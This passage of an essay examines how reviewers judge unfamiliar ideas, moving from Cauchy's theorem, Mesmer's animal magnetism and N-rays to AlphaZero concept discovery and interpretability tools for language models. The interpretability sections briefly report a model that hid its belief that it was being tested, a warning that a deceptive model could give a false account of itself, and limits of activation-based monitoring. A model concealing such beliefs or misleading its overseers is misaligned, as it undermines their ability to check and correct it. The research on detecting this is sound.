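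Historically, Lakatos's account fits Seidel best. Stokes came to nearly the same idea by comparing two orders of taking limits, and Gudermann came across it in his work on elliptic functions. Neither seems to have needed to search Cauchy's proof for a faulty lemma.

### Was Cauchy right after all?

Some mathematicians and historians argue that Cauchy's theorem was correct in his own terms. Cauchy often reasoned with infinitesimals, quantities greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hans Freudenthal, in a passage quoted in *A two-track tour of Cauchy’s Cours* (2021), found that Cauchy's arguments about limits mostly use infinitesimals and rarely use ε. Later mathematicians avoided infinitesimals because nobody had given them a rigorous basis. Abraham Robinson provided one in the 1960s with nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers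 to the ordinary ones.

In Robinson's system, n can be infinitely large. For such an n, xⁿ is infinitely close to 0 at every ordinary x below 1, but it is about 0.37 at x = 1 − 1/n, a point infinitely close to 1. Bascelli and colleagues work through the mirror image of this example. If a series has to converge at such points too, the series with partial sums xⁿ fails the condition and is not a counterexample to Cauchy's theorem. Robinson proved that convergence at all points, including these, is equivalent to uniform convergence.

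This reading fits the 1853 paper well. Katz and Katz (2011), in *Cauchy's continuum*, stress that Cauchy stated his condition with a single variable x and explicitly considered x = 1/n. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) argues that historians who call the condition uniform convergence must therefore accept that it involved infinitesimals.

Gert Schubring objected that Detlef Laugwitz, another defender of this reading, had credited Cauchy with a modern number system. Bascelli and colleagues reply that Laugwitz claimed only that infinitesimal methods match Cauchy's steps better than the usual modern methods do. Lakatos, in an essay published in 1978, thought both modern translations were unhistorical. He took Cauchy's x to be a variable that could change as n grew, as in x = 1/n. If a series of continuous functions must converge even when x changes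 this way, it converges uniformly, and the theorem is true without infinitesimals.

The evidence for 1821 is weaker. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) notes that Robinson himself assumed the original theorem required convergence only at ordinary points, which made it incorrect as stated. Cauchy's proof in the textbook has no substitution like x = 1/n, and he did not use one until 27 years after Abel's footnote.

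If Cauchy did mean the stronger condition from the start, his theorem was sound and Abel was wrong to reject it. Abel would have read "convergent" in a weaker sense than Cauchy intended, much as an Aristotelian and a Newtonian would mean different things by "motion". But Cauchy's readers would still have lacked the distinction, because they had one word for both conditions and the 1821 textbook did not specify which one a series had to meet.

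## Animal magnetism and N-rays: new ideas that reviewers rightly rejected

The obstetricians who rejected Semmelweis's claims lacked an idea they needed. But someone defending a false idea can say the same of his critics, and a reviewer who knows the Semmelweis case may be inclined to believe him. In 1784, a royal commission in Paris had to judge animal magnetism, a supposed healing fluid that nobody could see or weigh. In 1904, an American physicist had to judge N-rays, which only some people said they could detect. Neither existed, and the reviewers found good evidence of this without mastering the theory behind either.

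### Mesmer's fluid

Franz Mesmer, a German physician, came to Paris in 1778 after failing to win over the doctors of Vienna. He taught that an invisible fluid fills the universe and passes between the stars, the earth and living bodies. He said it had poles like a magnet, travelled with sound and bounced off mirrors. He called it animal magnetism and claimed it cured nervous diseases directly and other diseases indirectly. He could explain almost any failure, because he also said that people differed in how strongly they responded and that a few cancelled its effects on others just by being present.

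In 1780 Mesmer offered the Paris Faculty of Medicine a trial (translated in Donaldson 2014, *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*). Twenty-four patients would draw lots, and the Faculty would treat twelve in the ordinary way while Mesmer treated the rest, keeping his method secret. The Faculty refused without examining anything and threatened to expel Charles Deslon, the member who had presented the offer. One speaker wanted the Faculty to reject all new cures that went against sound medicine, a rule that would also have excluded the chlorine wash. The trial could have shown whether Mesmer's patients did much better than the others, but not that a fluid was responsible, because the patients would have known who was treating them.

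Four years later the king appointed a commission of four physicians and five members of the Academy of Sciences, including Benjamin Franklin, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly. Mesmer refused to deal with them, so they examined the practice of Deslon, by then his most prominent pupil. Deslon taught them the theory and the technique. His patients sat round a covered oak tub, each pressing an iron rod from the lid against the part that hurt, while someone played the piano. Deslon and his assistants "magnetised" them by pointing a finger or a rod, by staring, or by pressing on the abdomen, sometimes for hours. Some patients then had "crises", with convulsions, shrieks or uncontrollable laughter.

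Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge mainly by cures. The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism's *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners* explains why they refused. Many sick people recover without treatment, so a recovery proves little, and Mesmer had once made the same point. The commissioners decided instead to look for immediate effects on one person at a time.

The commissioners first tested magnetism on themselves. Deslon or a pupil magnetised them for two and a half hours once a week, and later on three days running, but they felt nothing they could attribute to it. Five of fourteen sick people felt something when magnetised. One of the five, François Grenet, had a tumour in his right eye but felt pain only in the left, although magnetism was supposed to reveal where a disease lay. The commissioners began to suspect that people felt what they expected to feel.

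### The blindfold trials

To find out, they varied what a subject believed independently of whether anyone was magnetising her. Their first subject was a woman who felt heat wherever a doctor named Jumelin pointed his hand. Jumelin had learned magnetism from conversation and ignored the poles, yet he got the usual effects. The commissioners blindfolded her, and he magnetised her stomach and back, but she felt heat in her head and pain in her eyes and left ear. They then let her think he was continuing while nobody did anything. She felt the same sensations, plus heat in her back. When he secretly started again a quarter of an hour later, her sensations faded.

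Jumelin's servant felt pricking when he could see an iron rod pointing at his forehead. Blindfolded, he felt nothing from the rod, but when asked about his forehead after it was taken away, he said something was moving across it. Even a man with a good knowledge of medicine reported sensations when nobody had begun magnetising him. Blindfolded and believing that someone had been doing so for ten minutes, he compared the heat in his loins to a stove.

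None of these people had convulsions, so the commissioners next tried to produce a crisis, which magnetised trees were said to cause. Deslon chose a boy of about twelve whom he knew to be sensitive, and magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden while the boy waited indoors. The boy knew he was going to a magnetised tree. The commissioners blindfolded him and had him hug four other trees for two minutes each, while Deslon stood at a distance and pointed his cane at the apricot tree. At the first tree, 27 feet from the apricot, the boy sweated, coughed and complained of a headache. He felt worse at the second and third, although they were 36 and 38 feet away, and said he thought he was getting close. At the fourth, 24 feet away, he fainted and his limbs stiffened.

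Deslon said that all trees are naturally magnetic and that his presence had strengthened their magnetism. The commissioners replied that in that case no one sensitive to magnetism could safely walk in a garden. They added that the boy had sat opposite Deslon in the coach and felt nothing.

On another day Deslon brought two women patients to Franklin's house and stayed in another room. The commissioners blindfolded one of them, dame P., and pretended to be talking to Deslon. After three minutes she began to shudder, then struck her hands together and stamped. The commissioners told the other, a seamstress they call Mlle B., that Deslon was magnetising her from behind a closed door. In the third minute she had a full crisis and bit her hand hard enough to leave tooth marks.

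Dame P. later went to Lavoisier's house for a trial with china cups, one of which Deslon had magnetised. She had a crisis in the anteroom from knowing that she was about to see Deslon. After she recovered, the commissioners handed her several ordinary cups. The second brought on symptoms and the fourth a full crisis. The commissioners acknowledged that this could have been the earlier attack returning. But when she asked for a drink, they gave it to her in the magnetised cup, and she drank calmly and said she felt much better. Later, while a physician was examining her eyes, somebody held the magnetised cup behind her head for twelve minutes, and she noticed nothing.

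So belief could cause a crisis without magnetism, but a defender could still say that magnetism also worked on people who didn't know it was being used. To test this, the commissioners sent for Mlle B. on the pretext of some sewing and seated her beside a doorway covered with paper, which Deslon had said magnetism could pass through. One of them magnetised her from the other side, a foot and a half away, while she chatted cheerfully. He then went into her room and magnetised her openly from the same distance, deliberately breaking Deslon's rule about the poles.

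| What Mlle B. believed | What the commissioners did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deslon was magnetising her through a door | Nothing | Full crisis in the third minute |
| She had come about some sewing | Magnetised her through paper for 30 minutes, by Deslon's rules | No effect |
| A commissioner was magnetising her | Magnetised her for 12 minutes, against Deslon's rules | First symptoms after three minutes, then a full crisis |

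He ended the crisis by saying it was time to stop and crossing his forefingers in front of her. According to Deslon's theory, he was still magnetising her exactly as before, but she recovered within three minutes.

The commissioners could run these tests in existing terms without accepting or understanding the fluid. Deslon said that a treated tree or cup would affect a sensitive person, that an untreated one would not, and that paper would not block the effect. Anybody could see whether a boy fainted, and at which tree. Deslon also had fewer excuses afterwards, because he had chosen the boy himself and had made the claim about paper beforehand.

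In *Lettres de M. Mesmer, a messieurs les auteurs du Journal de Paris*, Mesmer complained that the Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism had examined Deslon's practice, which Mesmer had rejected. The commission had expected this objection and answered that Deslon had trained under Mesmer, taught the same principles and produced the same crises. It added that the commissioners did not need to know any larger theory Mesmer might now have, just as people had learned what a lodestone does long before anyone could explain it.

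The trials have weaknesses. Most tested only one person, and the commissioners taking notes knew what was actually being done. The boy never reached the apricot tree, so his trial could not show that a treated tree has no effect. The trial with the paper partition tested treatment without belief, but on only one woman. Strictly, the results show only that the fluid was not needed to explain the crises. The commissioners concluded that it did not exist, on the principle that one should not assume a new cause when a known one is enough.

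### What "imagination" left unexplained

The commissioners blamed the crises on touch, imitation and, above all, imagination. They had shown that belief mattered but could not say how it made the boy faint. They suggested that pressing on the abdomen irritated the colon, which convulsed the diaphragm. They did not test this, and nobody had pressed on the boy's abdomen.

One of the commissioners' own trials shows how much was left to explain. A young woman had lost her voice when Jumelin magnetised her. When the commissioners repeated the experiment with her blindfolded, she could still speak, and at first she could also speak without the blindfold. Then she remarked that the operator's hand ought to come down to the level of her nose, as it had the first time. He lowered it, and in three quarters of a minute she could not talk. The effect lasted about a minute. Calling this suggestion, as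 people would today, does not alone explain why that gesture worked when the others had not.

Bailly told the Academy that such facts belonged to a new science of the influence of the mental on the physical. Donaldson sees this as the beginning of experimental psychology, and uses it to answer critics who say the commissioners cared only about discrediting the magnetisers. The commissioners also lacked a concept of how this influence worked, but their trials only had to show whether a crisis followed the treatment or the patient's belief in having been treated.

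Deslon conceded to the commissioners that the new agent might be nothing but imagination. Years earlier he had asked why doctors should not use the medicine of imagination if it worked better than the other kinds, which was an argument for black-box acceptance. The commissioners agreed that hope helps sick people recover, but they thought repeated convulsions were dangerous. They had not followed patients, so their trials did not show whether the treatment did any good. Donaldson thinks that hypnosis probably came out of later experiments with animal magnetism. If so, rejecting the whole practice along with the fluid would have been a mistake, like rejecting regenerators because of Ericsson's ship.

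### Rays that only some people could see

In 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy, was studying X-rays, which had been discovered eight years earlier. He used a tiny electric spark as a detector and judged by eye whether it grew brighter. A quartz prism seemed to bend whatever was brightening the spark. Prisms did not appear to bend X-rays, so he concluded that this was a new radiation and named it N-rays, after Nancy. He soon reported N-rays from gas lamps, the sun and hardened steel, and said that they passed through dry cigarette paper but not wet.

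The changes in brightness were very slight. Blondlot (1905), in *"N" Rays*, advises observers to keep silent and not to look straight at the spark or glowing screen, but to see it as an impressionist painter sees a landscape. He writes that this takes practice and that some people never succeed. His figures still looked precise. Two quartz lenses of different focal lengths gave 2.93 and 2.942 for the refractive index of quartz, which measures how strongly it bends the rays. But he already knew the first figure when he used the second lens, and he was judging by eye where a faint spark looked brightest.

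Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least thirty papers confirming the rays within a year. Tes' *Historic Blunders* says that dozens of scientists repeated the experiments, among them Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity. These confirmations were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the observers were mostly looking for a barely visible change that they expected to see, so their errors were likely to run in the same direction. The German physicists Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer could not repeat the results.

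Robert Wood, a physicist from Johns Hopkins University, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. His hosts showed him a spark that was supposed to dim when a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he moved his own hand in and out of the path and asked them to watch the screen and call out each time he did so. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

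They then showed Wood an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer located the bright and dark places by moving a thin line of luminous paint across the spectrum. The rays came through a slit two or three millimetres wide, yet the observers reported details smaller than a tenth of a millimetre. When Wood expressed surprise, they told him that this was one of the rays' "inexplicable and astonishing properties". The room was dark, so he quietly removed the prism. According to *September 1904*, a history column from the American Physical Society, Blondlot still insisted that he saw the same pattern.

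Wood also asked Blondlot and his assistant to tell from the screen which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Anyone who could really see the spectrum should have been right nearly every time. The trials alone are weak evidence about whether the two men were guessing, because guessing would give three wrong answers one time in eight. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face clearer. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the observer still reported the improvement.

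Blondlot's photographs showed a brighter spark with the rays than without. They looked more objective, but the spark's brightness varied by about 25% from moment to moment, and the person moving the plate by hand every five seconds knew which image was which. Wood proposed a test with two identical sealed screens, one containing wet paper and the other dry paper. One person would choose the screen each time, and another would take the photographs without knowing which screen was in use. Hines reports that the French Academy received only one more paper confirming N-rays in the following years.

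### "You cannot judge this"

Blondlot's colleagues had some reason to say that Wood's eyes were at fault, since musicians and microscopists do learn to perceive things that beginners miss. But a reviewer who lacks an ability or a concept can still test someone who claims to have it. Wood's eyes did not matter when he removed the prism, because he was testing people who said they could see the rays. Reviewers could test an AI system in the same way when it uses a concept it has invented.

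Changing an explanation after a failure is not always an evasion either. Semmelweis extended his theory to living patients, and the change gave him something new to try, which was washing between examinations. Deslon's claim that all trees are magnetic also had a consequence that people could check, and the commissioners pointed out that this consequence was false. If the observers at Nancy were merely tired, they could have rested and tried again.

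Carl Levy and Johann Klein faced an unfamiliar cause in Semmelweis's cadaveric matter, as the commissioners did in Mesmer's fluid. Unlike the two obstetricians, the commissioners asked the idea's defender what it predicted. They then added or removed the supposed cause themselves, varied the subject's beliefs separately, and watched what happened. Their job was easier because a crisis came within minutes and they could stop it, while childbed fever killed, and a death rate takes months to measure. Klein could not decently have told half his students to stop washing, but he could have kept Semmelweis on and agreed with him in advance what death rate, compared with the second clinic's, would count against washing.

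## Concepts found inside AlphaZero and language models

René Blondlot's colleagues claimed to see something that Robert Wood could not, and they failed when Wood tested them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, passes the equivalent test in chess because it plays far better than any person. Since it also learned only from games against itself, it may use ideas about chess that no human player has. Researchers have looked for such ideas in the numbers the program computes, and have tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. Others are looking for unfamiliar concepts in language models, where it is much harder to tell whether a concept is useful.

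### Finding a direction in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find knowledge that a machine has and people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They assumed that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input such as a chess position. The last layer of AlphaZero's main network has 16,384 of these numbers. A direction gives each one a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score that should be high when the concept is present.

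The difficulty was to find a direction without knowing in advance what it stood for. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one line of play. The researchers compared that line with lines that AlphaZero had rated lower or explored less. They ignored pairs that it had rated about equally, since it might have chosen between those at random. If a concept lay behind the chosen plan, its score should be higher along the better line than along the worse one. They therefore solved this problem:

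minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the direction, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves in the better and worse lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, and keeping it small pushes most weights to zero. Suppose there are only three activations, with values 5, 2 and 1 in the better line and 1, 4 and 1 in the worse. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 5 and 1, so they meet the condition using a single activation. Three zeros would also meet it, so in practice the scores have to differ by some minimum amount. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

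In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues checked the method on concepts that chess players already have. They found directions from labelled positions and tested them on new ones. The condition held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces and in 92% for strategic themes, but in only 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along a theme's direction could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the program uses such directions when it chooses a move.

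### Teachability and novelty

The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by searching only positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. Most of the directions they found were still useless for their purpose, because some represented familiar ideas and others applied to only one position.

The researchers first filtered the directions by teachability. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the better line from the worse. They then chose as a student an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student to copy the finished program's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They measured teachability by how much more often the student agreed with the finished program in positions it had not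 seen.

As a check on whether any lessons from a stronger player would help, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than students who trained on concept positions. Fifty passes through a small set of concept positions brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. However, students who had studied a concept also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was general. Keeping only the directions that a student could learn from removed 97.6% of them.

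The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent dimensions the activations covered. In the last main layer, the activations covered 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. As raw inputs, AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones, covering 728 dimensions against 730. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from patterns typical of one set of games or the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns matched it more closely than the human patterns did, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 24 of every 1,000 directions passed the first filter, and 17 or 18 passed both.

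A concept that passes the filter as "novel" may not be new to human players. The filter compares two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and the network may represent positions in more detail when they come from the kind of game it trained on. A grandmaster might also know an idea well but seldom get to play it.

### Four grandmasters try to learn

The next step was to find out whether people could learn the remaining concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part, all of them current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase:

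1. The player chose a move in each puzzle, which gave a starting score.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concept was. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

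| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black would want to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then moved it back to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king weaker. In one line, White can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be losing without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

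Another player did worse after the lesson. In the first phase, the player found the right move in a position where White was a pawn down but had more space. In the last phase, on the same concept, they rejected AlphaZero's move because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material.

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits their counts gives at least about 0.32. The gain is still more than twice 0.32, so the improvement was probably real.

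The cause of the improvement is less clear. The study had no control group of players who studied random lines from AlphaZero's games, although it did make this comparison for the student networks. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned either the specific concepts or just to look for moves that seem unnatural, and they call the trial a proof of concept. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

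No one knows exactly what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues write that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what their example puzzles have in common. One player called a plan "not natural", though its parts, such as provoking a pawn move or sacrificing a queen, were familiar. So the study tested whether people could learn a concept without first having to put it into words.

The researchers could mark the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's moves without understanding the concepts themselves, because chess games have clear results and AlphaZero's record shows that its moves are good. Anyone who doubted a move could have a strong chess program play out the position. The trial did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

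### New words for a model's concepts

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, produce advice, arguments and plans, most of which have no final score to show which was best. In *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) treat the difference between human and machine concepts as a communication problem and propose inventing words to solve it. A new word could let people refer to something in the model before they fully understand it.

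A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To add a new word, researchers create a new list and adjust only those numbers until prompts containing the word produce the intended kind of answer. Since nothing else in the model changes, people can use the new word in ordinary sentences alongside the old ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word to control the length of answers and another to make answers more varied, both human concepts that they wanted the model to follow. They trained a third to stand for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could see what kinds of answers it produces.

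They also think new words would guard against seeing human concepts where there are none. Researchers once found a neuron (a single unit in a network) whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. An invented word would remind people that the network's concept may differ from the human one, much as Aristotelians and Newtonians mean different things by "motion".

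A critic could reply that a long enough description in existing words can convey any idea. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be true, but point out that it would be hard to talk about houses if people had to describe one each time. This is a good argument for short names, but it doesn't show that there are machine concepts ordinary language can't describe.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers trained a new word to make Google's small Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, it gave "lack". Using "lack" in an instruction to Gemma does produce short answers, but a human reader would find it nearly useless as a description of them. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects the model in the intended way although people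 would never expect it to.

In this experiment the researchers knew what the new word was for, and they could check it by counting the sentences in each answer. The word for a model's own notion of a good answer is harder to check. People can collect answers it produces and look for what they share, but if they have no concept for what the answers share, they may settle on the nearest familiar one.

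### Letting the model teach

A model could also explain its concepts in conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chess tutor that combines AlphaZero's skill with a language model. The tutor works out what a player already understands, perhaps sacrifices but not slow positional play. It then introduces a concept under an invented name, sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answers questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, only saw lines of moves and could not ask why AlphaZero had rejected their choices.

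This is a proposal, and it would be hard to test. The learner's questions shape each lesson, so controlled comparisons are difficult. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether people get better at some task afterwards, such as finding faults in a model faster. They also warn that the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could teach a false account of itself, and a learner new to the concept would find it hard to notice. As one remedy, they suggest altering the model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations still fit what it does.

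### Translating activations into text

Other tools read activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one from the AI company Anthropic. It has two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that passage alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the company cannot check an explanation directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Training instead rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original.

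In tests on three Claude models, the tool's explanations became more informative as training went on. They revealed, for example, that a model had inferred a user's occupation from context. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm such findings with other methods because the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being true.

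Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation from its text description shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose an activation encodes sarcasm, and the verbalizer always turns it into a passage about lighthouses. If the reconstructor has learned to turn such passages back into that activation, the pair gets a perfect score, but the reader learns something false. The word "lack" worked in a similar way for Gemma.

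Measurements support the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev that used explanations from a tool of this kind to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates. The method succeeded 95.7% of the time. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from the activations, were better than the explanations at sorting the same activations into categories. Chalnev took the high score mainly as evidence that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

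More training can make this worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training continued with the usual method, explanations became better at predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more details that the context did not support. Chen's alternative scores an explanation by the range of activations it could describe, rather than by one reconstructed activation. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details.

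*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks explanations one claim at a time, because a good reconstruction does not guarantee that every claim is true. The researchers generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling in a fixed template, so they knew exactly what information each activation could hold. This is a sound way to catch false claims, but it covers only facts the researchers can write into a template, and so only concepts they already have.

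The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, is a method for finding patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens outputs a set of existing words, so if a model used a concept that had no word, the lens could at best show words that tend to go with it.

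Anthropic is relying more on methods like these. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly for a full account of their mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the head of this work explains that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already monitors models partly with tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

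### Locating a concept before anyone can say what it means

These tools all try to put activations into words. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask what researchers should do if a model uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, which they call a xeno-representation. Their main point is that identifying a representation and interpreting it are separate tasks. Researchers could know where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens when they change it, without being able to say what it means. AlphaZero's concepts were partly like this, since Schut and colleagues could calculate a direction and find puzzles for it but struggled to describe it.

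Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns with three properties: they recur across many inputs, changing them alters the model's behaviour in a specific way, and attempts to label them give weak or inconsistent answers. To check the second property, researchers would compare the effect of changing a pattern with the effects of random changes of the same size, since disturbing almost any part of a network has some effect. They would also use fresh data, because a search through thousands of patterns will find some that seem to matter by chance.

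The effect need not make sense to anyone, as long as people can measure it. In one hypothetical example, strengthening a pattern makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Another hypothetical pattern responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a program's result. A person might call all of these broken expectations, but the model could be using a more exact distinction.

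The third property is the weakest evidence. Labels may fail because the labelling tools are poor, the pattern mixes several ordinary concepts, or the right concept belongs to a field the researchers have never studied. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a pattern with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people can describe. It treats any set of internal states as a property, so "the model is representing Paris" corresponds to the set of states in which this is so. The argument then has three steps:

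1. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and it is possible to arrange all such strings in one numbered list.
2. If a model has infinitely many possible states, no numbered list can include every set of those states, as the mathematician Georg Cantor proved.
3. So some properties have no description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have finitely many states, so in principle someone could describe any property by listing the states that have it. The list would usually be impossibly long. A tiny network with 20 units, each either on or off, has about a million states and therefore about 10^315,653 properties. There are only about 10^2,000 texts of up to 1,000 characters using 100 different symbols, so nearly all the properties of even this network have no description that would fit on a page.

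The argument is valid, but it shows little about language models. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that the network's processing never distinguishes from other states. The same argument applies to an ordinary thermometer if its liquid can stand at infinitely many heights, but nobody would conclude that thermometers have concepts beyond human understanding.

Every distinction that a network uses has a finite description, because the network is a finite set of numbers and rules. For example, "the states in which this weighted sum exceeds 3" describes one exactly, even if nobody knows why it matters. We don't yet know whether each distinction also has a short description that uses ideas people can understand, and counting cannot settle that. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

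### Do models mostly share human concepts?

Most of a language model's concepts are probably familiar to people. The model learns mainly from text that people wrote, and the categories people use are among the strongest regularities in that text. Developers then train it further on human instructions and judgments. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, text or feedback, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. This suggests that those concepts probably reflect the structure of chess, and that a system trained on human writing should share even more concepts with people.

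In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in single neurons to flaws in the design of early networks and to weak tools for studying them. Many researchers had concluded that networks mix concepts this way, partly because one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

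Some researchers also think that capable models converge on similar internal representations because they all model the same world, but this is disputed. Pierucci and colleagues report that when other researchers corrected the comparisons for model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, though models still tended to represent the same items as most alike. Two models could also share a concept that people lack, so similarity between models does not show that people would understand them.

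Pierucci and colleagues have a better reply to the claim that models mostly share human concepts. Researchers usually decide what to look for, such as deception or sentiment, and then search the model for it, so they find concepts they already had. This objection is weaker against Cammarata, who starts from the network's neurons. But people still decide whether a neuron makes sense, and they may apply a familiar label to something merely similar, as critics of the word "sentiment" warn. A distinction could also depend on many neurons together, even if each one seems easy to understand alone.

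Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass human abilities. The AlphaZero study gives this some support, since it looked for ideas that a superhuman player had learned late in training and found some that surprised world champions. But the champions could apparently learn at least part of them from a few examples. Pierucci and colleagues make the stronger claim that models may use distinctions people cannot adequately conceive. They offer hypothetical examples and a way to search for such distinctions, but no actual case in a language model.

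## AI proofs that a computer has checked and few people understand

Researchers could judge AlphaZero's concepts without understanding them because its moves won games. Mathematics offers a stronger test, since a computer can check a proof step by step. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. But a computer had already checked many of them, so mathematicians had good reason to accept those theorems even when the proofs used ideas new to everyone.

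### The Unique Games theorem

One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which a player colours many boxes, each with one of k colours, following rules about pairs of boxes. In every rule, the colour of one box determines the colour of the other, so if the first box is red, the second might have to be blue.

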